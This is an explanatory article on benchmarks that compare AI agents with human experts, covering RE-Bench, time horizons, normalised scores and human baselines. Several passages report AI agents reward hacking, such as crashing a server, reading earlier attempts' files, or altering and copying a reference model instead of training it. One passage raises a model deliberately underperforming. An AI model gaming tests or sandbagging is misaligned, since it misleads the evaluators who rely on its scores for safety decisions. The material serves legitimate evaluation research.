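# Benchmarks that compare AI agents with human experts: human reference points, contamination control and model judges

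## How an agent benchmark works and why it needs a human reference

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, files or web search. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing agents, with rules for running and scoring them. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can work through a hard problem, such as debugging software, by using tools repeatedly and responding to what they return. The agent usually has to produce a piece of work, such as a repaired program, a trained model or a spreadsheet. Some tasks would take a skilled person hours or days, and the obvious comparison for those is with what skilled people achieve on the same task.

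One reason to run these tests is to find out whether AI could automate AI research. If agents could do the work of the people who build AI systems, AI might advance faster than its safeguards, and developers and safety evaluators want to know before that happens. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared four versions of a research agent on benchmarks that had not been used to select them.

 

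Developers also tie test results to precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity. After OpenAI determined that the model might reach the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, it tightened access to saved copies of the model and monitored all the model's tool use inside the company. A threshold for automated research could work the same way, but it would need a human reference, since the question is whether an agent can replace a researcher.

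### One task from instructions to score

In an invented task, a town wants to forecast the level of its river one day ahead. The agent receives a one-page task description that states the goal, the measure of success (average error in metres, lower is better) and the file to hand in. It also receives starting files, which contain ten years of river and rainfall readings and a short program that forecasts tomorrow's level by repeating today's. That program has an average error of 0.52 metres.

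The agent works on an isolated machine that evaluators can reset to the same state before every attempt. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks collected from industry experts, gives this machine separate folders for the input files, the software, the agent's output and the correct results. The agent cannot see the folder of correct results. Resetting the machine matters because files left over from earlier attempts can help the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal tests the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier attempts.

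A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold (also called a harness) to act on that text. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. For example, when the model writes a command to train a forecasting program, the scaffold runs the command and returns the result or the error message, and the model then writes its next step. *Messier* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, because the same model can score very differently under different scaffolds.

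Each attempt also has a budget, a limit on time, computing or money. For the river task it is eight hours on one graphics processor. Real budgets vary widely. *TML-Bench* (2026) allows 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for problems with tabular data, while *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports runs of 24 and 48 hours on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The detailed rules also affect scores. In *TML-Bench*, an agent that overruns counts as timed out even if it has already written a submission file.

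Within its eight hours, the agent trains forecasting programs on the first eight years of readings and checks them on the last two, the validation data. Its best program has an error of 0.29 on those two years. The error would probably be higher on new data, because an agent that tries fifty variants and keeps the best will partly pick the one that happened to suit those years. Evaluators therefore keep some test data hidden from the agent, here an eleventh year. *FML-bench* (2026) shows the agent only validation results while it works, then runs the version with the best result once on the hidden data.

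The grader runs last and first checks that the forecast file exists and has a row for each day. *OmniStepBench* (2026) writes such a check as a product with a factor of one or zero for each required file, so a single missing or malformed file makes the product zero. The grader then compares the forecasts with the eleventh year's readings and returns the score, an error of 0.31.

### Programs and judges as graders

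The river task can use programmatic grading, in which fixed code compares the output with a known result, runs tests on it or inspects the state of the machine. If the town had asked for a report on flood defences, no simple program could grade it, so a human expert or a model judge would have to. A model judge is a language model that grades submissions or decides whether they are valid. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

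Grading with code is fast, cheap and repeatable, as Anthropic notes, but it can reject good work in a form that its designers did not foresee. Model judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need checking against human experts, who are slow and expensive. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes judges that are themselves agents. BankerToolBench, a finance benchmark, gives its judge the same tools as the agent under test, so the judge can run code to check the formulas in a spreadsheet.

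### How this differs from a question-and-answer test

In a question-and-answer test, the model answers a prompt and a grader checks the answer. Well-known examples are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) counts neither as an agent benchmark. It looks for tasks that models do badly on in a single attempt and that require several rounds of acting and observing the result.

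With those extra rounds, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and an agent with tools may find a route to the answer that the designers never intended. The agent's final message is also poor evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, and the grader has to check the database for the reservation.

The scores also differ. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25% and the maximum is 100%. The river task has no such ceiling, because nobody can forecast a river perfectly or know in advance how close a forecast can get.

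### What an error of 0.31 means

The agent's 0.31 beats the starting program's 0.52, but that program was deliberately crude. Suppose that experienced hydrologists, with the same files, machine and eight hours, reach a median error of 0.24. Evaluators can then compute a normalised score, which rescales the result so that 0 stands for the weak starting point and 1 for the human result:

$$\frac{\text{starting error} - \text{agent's error}}{\text{starting error} - \text{human error}} = \frac{0.52 - 0.31}{0.52 - 0.24} = 0.75$$

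The agent has made three quarters of the improvement that the experts made. If the experts had reached only 0.45, the same forecast would score 0.21/0.07 = 3, three times the human improvement. *AIM* (2026) applies this kind of scale to research tasks from a benchmark called AutoLab. In one task, the agent selects training data for a small language model, and an accuracy of 0.38 counts as 0 while 0.48 counts as 1. An accuracy of 0.43 therefore scores 0.5, halfway to the reference.

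Raw counts also need a human reference, because a reader can learn almost nothing from an agent's action count alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based environments.

A human reference is the human result against which evaluators read an agent's score, and it comes in several kinds:

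- Evaluators can recruit experts to attempt the benchmark's own tasks, which yields an expert baseline, as the research group METR did for its machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench.
- They can place the agent in the ranking of a past competition, as MLE-bench does with Kaggle contests.
- They can use the published best result, often called the state of the art, which is the reference in AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks that *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes.
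- They can compare the agent's output with a professional's finished work, as in GDPval, where experts compare the two without knowing which is which.

Not every use of a benchmark requires a human reference. Evaluators who only want to know which of two agents forecasts better can compare the agents' raw errors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lets developers explain why a human comparison would be unsuitable or infeasible and offer an alternative, such as earlier models' scores. But a ranking of agents cannot show whether the best one is close to expert performance.

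### Mean scores, best-of-k scores and luck

Agents rarely do the same thing twice. Suppose five separate runs of the river task end with errors of 0.31, 0.26, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.45. The mean error is 0.35, a normalised score of 0.61. The best-of-five error is 0.26, a normalised score of 0.93, which is almost level with the experts. For best-of-two, evaluators can average the lower error from each of the ten possible pairs, which gives about 0.30.

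The mean score across attempts estimates what a user should expect from one attempt. A best-of-k score estimates what is possible with k attempts and a reliable way to recognise the best one. If evaluators choose the best attempt by its hidden test score, they use information that the agent did not have. Five eight-hour attempts also take forty hours of computing, so comparing the best of them with a single eight-hour human attempt favours the agent.

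For tasks with a pass mark, the usual measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the formulas for a task with c successes in m runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

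If a river forecast needs an error below 0.32 to pass, two of the five runs pass. The chance of success is then 40% on one attempt, 70% on at least one of two attempts (pass@2) and 10% on both (pass^2). A coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues showed similar gaps, solving 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five attempts and 15.5% on all five.

One study ran each of its agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, so a reported gain of two or three points from a single run may be luck. Scores on individual tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two runs of the same expense-reimbursement task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least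 once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, results on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but overall scores varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The ranking barely changed, and the leading agent came first in all three rounds with scores from 32.7% to 40.2%. Some agents are also more consistent than others. The agent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, had a pass rate of 87.2% with one attempt and 88.0% with five, so retrying hardly helped. Noise matters most when a benchmark has few tasks or an agent's score is close to the human reference.

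### Three conditions for a meaningful comparison

A comparison between an agent and people is meaningful only if the human reference is sound, the agent has no access to the answer, and the grader is correct. More runs can reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot fix a problem with any of these.

Suppose the hydrologists had two hours instead of eight and reached only 0.40. The agent's normalised score would rise from 0.75 to 1.75, although its forecast had not changed. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines need more rigour and transparency to allow meaningful comparisons. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. It also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits questions about general human ability,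 but it would be a poor choice for testing whether an agent can replace a hydrologist.

The second condition fails if the eleventh year of readings is on the water authority's website and the agent downloads it. The error drops to nearly zero, and the score no longer measures forecasting. Contamination is access to a benchmark's tasks or answers, during training or the test, that raises the score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of security challenges and installing newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. Evaluators can limit the risk by keeping tasks private, as Sun and colleagues did with all but 150 of their 1,490 tasks. They can also choose tasks newer than the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

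Suppose the grader's designers forgot to check the number of rows, so it averages the error over whatever days the file contains. An agent could then get a tiny error by submitting forecasts only for calm summer days. Raising the measured score in a way the task does not permit is called reward hacking. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one of CAISI's internal security benchmarks, a model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

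Graders can also make agents look worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the errors and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. METR found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the target.

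## Human experts attempting the same tasks

To set an expert baseline, evaluators have recruited experts attempt the benchmark's own tasks under stated conditions, then choose a statistic of their scores as the threshold for "human level". Changing the experts, the conditions or the statistic can raise or lower that threshold even when the agent's work stays the same.

For the river task, evaluators could recruit hydrologists, who understand rivers, or data scientists, who understand forecasting programs, and call either group experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that "expert" is open to wide interpretation and that a sample from a single research group may be biased. Preparation and tools also affect how well experts do. A hydrologist who has never seen the test machine may spend the first hour finding the files, and one without web access may spend another trying to remember how a piece of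 software works.

Pay affects how hard experts try, and one on a flat hourly rate has little reason to work hard for a small improvement in the eighth hour. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample text in which experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 if they score above certain thresholds. If experts don't try hard, their scores will set too low a baseline, and the agent will look more capable (in a safety test, more dangerous) than it is.

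### Mean, median or best

Suppose five hydrologists attempt the river task and reach errors of 0.18, 0.22, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46 metres. The starting program's error is 0.52 and the agent's is 0.31, as before. The agent's normalised score then depends on which human result stands for 1:

| Human reference | Error | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Best hydrologist | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Median | 0.24 | 0.75 |
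| Mean | 0.28 | 0.88 |

An agent with an error of 0.26 would do better than the experts' mean but worse than their median, so two honest evaluators could report opposite conclusions about whether it outperforms the experts.

The mean is sensitive to failures. If a sixth hydrologist gives up and the evaluators record the starting error of 0.52 as that hydrologist's result, the mean rises to 0.32 and the original agent now does better than the average expert. Leaving the failure out is fair only if the evaluators also leave out the agent's failed runs.

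The best result has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how many people took part. If evaluators draw *n* people at random from a profession, the best of them will on average stand at this point in the profession's ranking:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The best of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of their profession. The best of five is at the 83rd, and the best of fifty is at the 98th. An agent that beats the best human in a small sample may therefore have beaten only a fairly good one. Small samples also make the median unreliable. Half the time, two randomly chosen experts fall on the same side of their profession's true median.

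Evaluators can compare an agent with the median expert to judge whether it could stand in for an ordinary member of the profession, or with the best expert to judge whether it can do something that hardly anyone can. The second comparison is suitable only if they report how many people they tested. They can also report the agent's percentile among the experts, which shows more than a comparison with any single score.

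### RE-Bench

Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to test whether agents could do the work of AI research engineers. It has seven environments, each with a task, starting files, a machine and a scoring program. The human data come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, about ten attempts per environment.

In two of the tasks, the participant tries to make code faster, either a program that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further) or code for a graphics processor. Three tasks are about reducing a model's prediction error. In these, the participant repairs a corrupted model, uses small experiments to predict good settings for a large one, or builds a model without some of the usual operations. The last two are about raising a model's success rate, by fine-tuning a small model to answer questions or by writing a scaffold that helps a model solve programming-contest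 problems.

Neev Parikh of METR explained the design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The designers wanted participants to score above zero fairly quickly but still have room to improve after eight hours. They avoided tasks whose solutions a model could have memorised from the internet, and no task needs more than six graphics processors. They gave people and agents equal time because it was the simplest option; equal spending would have required separate budgets for labour and computing.

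Each environment measures results in its own unit, so Wijk and colleagues normalised the scores. As in the river task, 0 is the starting result, but 1 is the score of a strong reference solution that a person wrote in advance. About 82% of the experts' eight-hour attempts scored above 0, but only 24% matched or exceeded 1.

With a total budget of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. According to The Cognitive Revolution, people accomplish little in the first two hours because they are still getting familiar with the task, but they keep making progress after that. The agents of the time made progress almost immediately but later got stuck in loops. At eight hours, agents built on leading models ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles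 of the experts.

Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour figure describes people who had planned for eight. An expert who expected to stop after two might have gone for a quick gain first. The 32-hour budget covers several attempts, of which only the best counts, so the human figure is the best of four eight-hour attempts. It shows what an employer could get by hiring four experts for a day and keeping the best result, which may differ from what one expert would achieve in four days.

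### What later models scored

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) repeat the finding that agents led on short time budgets and trailed on long ones in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey of research agents, and say they found no later results. However, METR published later results in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), where DeepSeek-V3 matched an expert at the 24th percentile when given eight hours per task. Google DeepMind also uses RE-Bench to decide whether its models are approaching a dangerous level of ability in AI research.

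Google's version differs from the original by leaving out the two tasks that need internet access and dividing the 32-hour budget into 16 two-hour attempts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The evaluators run 24 attempts, repeatedly draw samples of 16 and take the highest score in each sample. For the task of predicting a large model's best settings, they use the mean instead, because the agent cannot see its score and so could not pick out its best attempt.

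Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reported an average normalised score of 1.27 for that model in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both scores are higher than those of the human-written reference solutions, but they are mostly based on the best of 16 attempts, so a single two-hour attempt would usually score lower.

The most striking result was on the fine-tuning program, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution takes 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline, which is right for speed, since 47 is half of 94. On the scale from 0 to 1, measured in seconds, the score would be

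$$\frac{300-47}{300-94} = 1.23,$$

and on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the running time counts equally, it would be 1.60. One result can thus be 23%, 60% or 100% better than the human reference, depending on the arithmetic.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* identifies the same task as the most hackable and recounts METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment instead of doing the intended work. The task requires the finished model to stay close to a reference model. In the interview, Parikh describes an agent that skipped the training, altered the reference model and copied it over, which met the criteria with no training time. Evaluators therefore need to read the logs before they accept a very short running time as a success.

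### From a low score to low risk

AI developers use RE-Bench to argue that their models are not yet dangerous in one particular way. Google DeepMind wants to know whether a model could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The argument from a low score has five premises:

1. The agent scored much lower than the experts.
2. The agent and the experts worked under equal conditions.
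3. The agent's score reflects its full ability.
4. The experts' real work is at least as hard for the agent as the benchmark's tasks.
5. The recruited experts were no better at these tasks than the researchers whom the agent would replace.

It follows that the agent cannot yet replace those researchers.

RE-Bench gives agents and human experts equal time, while Google's definition concerns cost. If a two-hour agent run costs far less than two hours of an engineer's salary, a company could pay for many more runs than the benchmark allows, and an agent that does worse than the expert in equal time might do better for the same money.

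An agent can score below its full ability if its scaffold or instructions don't suit the model. METR found DeepSeek-V3 very sensitive to its scaffold. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with METR's scaffold from the 2024 study, almost unchanged. This makes the scores easier to compare with those from 2024, but a scaffold built for 2024 models may hold back a later model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to describe the prompts, tools and scaffold, and for full credit also the limits on time and text, so that outsiders can judge whether a low score reflects the model or the setup. A model that deliberately did badly would also score below its full ability, and a better scaffold would not fix this.

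RE-Bench's tasks have a clear measure of success and fit into a working day. A research team also has to choose what to work on, interpret confusing results and keep a project going for months. An agent that struggles with RE-Bench's tasks will presumably struggle with this other work too. Google DeepMind reasons similarly that because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This is a strong argument that the model couldn't replace a whole team, which has to be able to do everything, but a weaker argument that it couldn't speed a team up. An agent could be poor at writing code for graphics processors and still save researchers a great deal of time by reading papers or fixing bugs.

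The argument that an agent can't replace a company's engineers because it loses to human experts depends on the experts being no better than those engineers. The participants in RE-Bench were skilled but new to the particular problem, whereas a company's own engineers may have worked on the same program for a year. An agent that loses to newcomers would very probably lose to those engineers too, so the participants' unfamiliarity makes the argument safer. The risk is in recruiting unusually good people, because an agent could lose to elite researchers and still be able to replace an ordinary team.

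Cheating doesn't weaken the argument either, because reward hacking raises scores. An agent that scores low despite cheating is at least as weak as it looks.

These comparisons support a safety argument only while agents' scores are low. A high score doesn't show that an agent can replace a research team, because real research may be harder and the team knows its problems better than the newcomers did. But it does undermine the argument that a model is safe because it does much worse than experts. With averages of 1.04 and 1.27, Google's models no longer clearly do much worse. Checking this would require the experts' own 32-hour scores on the five tasks, since the reference solution is only one person's answer. Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for AI research, so its safety case now depends on whether that threshold is in the right place. The company also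 assumes that if a model is below the threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level itself. Expert baselines can't support that assumption, because it is a forecast about the speed of progress.

### When the human has an AI assistant

RE-Bench tested whether an agent could match a skilled person. That comparison is harder to define when skilled people do their work with AI. This problem arose in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can do the job of an applied scientist who builds AI tools for a business. In one of the seven tasks, the tool has to check suppliers' invoices against contracts and company policy. The builder interviews a simulated customer, explores the company's systems, writes the tool and submits it, and the benchmark scores the tool on new data.

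Two people attempted each task, which neither had written, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent ran on the same model with a three-hour limit, and its score is the mean of three successful builds. The comparison was therefore between Opus 4.8 working alone and Opus 4.8 directed by a person.

Whether the agent beat the people depends on which human score it is compared with. Averaged over the seven tasks, the agent scored 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the weaker human attempt at each task, 0.58 for the mean of the two attempts and 0.66 for the stronger attempt. On some tasks the choice doesn't matter. Both people scored 0.99 at invoice checking and the agent 0.72, while the agent's 0.70 at making slides beat both people (0.43 and 0.64). On the other tasks, a different pair of participants could easily have changed the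 order. Two attempts are enough to show that a task is possible and roughly how hard it is, but Srivastava and colleagues rightly claim only that each attempt is a comparison point.

What the people added may be partly explained by how much they learned from the simulated customer. They got 83% of the relevant requirements, while the best model, the newer Claude Opus 5, got 65%. Builds tended to score higher when more requirements had been uncovered, but mostly because stronger models were better at both asking and building. Among models of similar strength, the link was weak.

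Because the human experts in AppSci-Bench used an AI assistant, comparing agents with them measures whether the work gets worse when the person leaves. A baseline of unaided experts would instead measure whether an agent can do what a person can do. The comparison with assisted experts is the practical one for an employer who already gives staff an AI assistant, but it cannot show how much of the human score came from the person. To measure that, evaluators would need a third group who worked without AI, which AppSci-Bench does not include.

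An AI-assisted baseline also goes out of date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends human experts partly because their performance is more stable than the latest best result. Once the experts use AI, their scores can rise with every new model, and evaluators would have to repeat the human tests to keep the comparison fair. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* avoids this by giving experts the internet but no AI tools. This makes the baseline more stable, but some professions are moving away from working without AI. Evaluators should test both groups if they can afford to, and otherwise should at least name any assistant the experts used and its version, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

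### What evaluators should report about the people

Published guidance on human baselines varies widely in detail. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark designers, covers the subject in a single item, on whether the benchmark includes a human performance level. A baseline from two volunteers working for an hour would satisfy that item as fully as RE-Bench's baseline from 61 experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for a large sample, which is much easier to recruit from the general adult population than from specialists who must each spend a working day on the tasks.

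The most detailed rules are in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They concern chemical and biological tests, but the standard's developers expect that others could extend it fairly easily to areas such as AI self-improvement. It distinguishes a minimum from full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them |
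| Results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, and the reason for choosing that summary |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated the participants, and how long they actually spent |

Developers also have to disclose likely bias in the sample and important differences between the human test and the AI test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends a power calculation, which estimates in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

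A developer that borrows a human baseline has to repeat all these details in its own report, even if the original study already gives them. For example, Google compared Gemini's RE-Bench results with human results from Wijk and colleagues. The human experts worked on seven tasks in eight-hour attempts, while Gemini worked on five of those tasks in two-hour attempts. Readers need to know this to compare the scores.

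## Measuring agents in human hours, computing or money

A normalised score of 1.27 on RE-Bench is hard to interpret outside that benchmark. An employer or a regulator would rather know how long a task a model can handle, or how the cost of its work compares with a person's. Researchers have proposed three measures in more familiar units. METR's time horizon is in hours of human work, the TasteVal benchmark's compute multiplier compares hours of computing, and METR's expenditure horizon is in dollars.

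### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human working time required for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

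The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours. The set also includes the seven RE-Bench environments.

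Kwa and colleagues used over 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, to find out how long the tasks take. The attempts covered 148 of the 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. A task's human time is the geometric mean of its successful attempts, so if one success takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, so a task with a continuous score needs a pass mark. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

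$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the task's human time and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h* the probability is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon, while *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same equation is simpler as odds:

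$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1 has odds of 2/8, or one to four, on an eight-hour task, which is a 20% chance of success. On a half-hour task its odds are four to one, an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

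An employer might want 99% reliability. For this agent, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the measurement.

The curve also doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which third a task belongs to can predict the outcome much better than from the curve alone.

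Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon rose from two seconds (GPT-2) to 110 minutes (OpenAI's o3). Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate but changes the slope little.

### Whose hours they are

Human hours are a useful unit only if it is clear who is doing the work. METR's professionals did not know the projects their tasks came from. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

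A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. A company that interprets a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by its experienced staff would overestimate the agent.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the human times exclude the rest. If one person solves a task in three hours and another gives up after six, the recorded time is three hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that including the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

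The same reanalysis tested what would happen if the recorded times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Horizons moved by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could become 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double, but METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect it. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

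Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

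### Horizons beyond 16 hours

The horizon is hardest to measure for the most capable models. When an agent passes nearly all the tasks, its curve falls to 50% near or beyond the length of the longest task, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate substantially. For example, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

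*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally but had expected slower progress, with a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026.

The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. The larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

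METR responded with new tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

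Longer tasks help with the shortage at the upper end, but their human times are again estimates, since few organisations can pay several experts to spend weeks on the same problem. For tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation, knowing that a person needs a day is of little use unless someone can also decide whether the result is good enough to pass.

### TasteVal and the compute multiplier

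Pass marks also discard information. An agent that just misses the mark gets the same result as one that does nothing, and an agent that far exceeds it gets no extra credit. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids pass marks by comparing how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same score.

TasteVal is meant to measure experimental research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. An agent's score on RE-Bench depends on both this skill and the ability to write code. In TasteVal, the model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments, while a separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Opus 4.8. Human experts direct the same Coder, which is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

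The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), and must finish within 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts were not allowed to use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt at each task became the baseline.

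At a score that both have reached, the compute multiplier is

$$\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed}}$$

Suppose the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reaches after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the two are compared at the model's final score. If the model took all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same GPU, but may not mean that half as many GPUs would be enough.

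Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which is the normalised score at the end of the run, with the expert's result as 1. It does not depend on how quickly the result came. If the model in the example uses its remaining 20 hours to reach a score of 1.5, its performance multiplier is 1.5.

The best model, Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, but a performance multiplier of only 1.14. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had compute multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so either model could be behind the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them.

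Each model's figure is an average over six runs per task, while the experts' figure is the best of about three attempts. By the rule for the best of *n* people, the best of three is on average at the 75th percentile of the profession. A typical run of Opus 5.5 therefore did better than an above-average expert.

### Two trends from the same runs

Among 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, the leading models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

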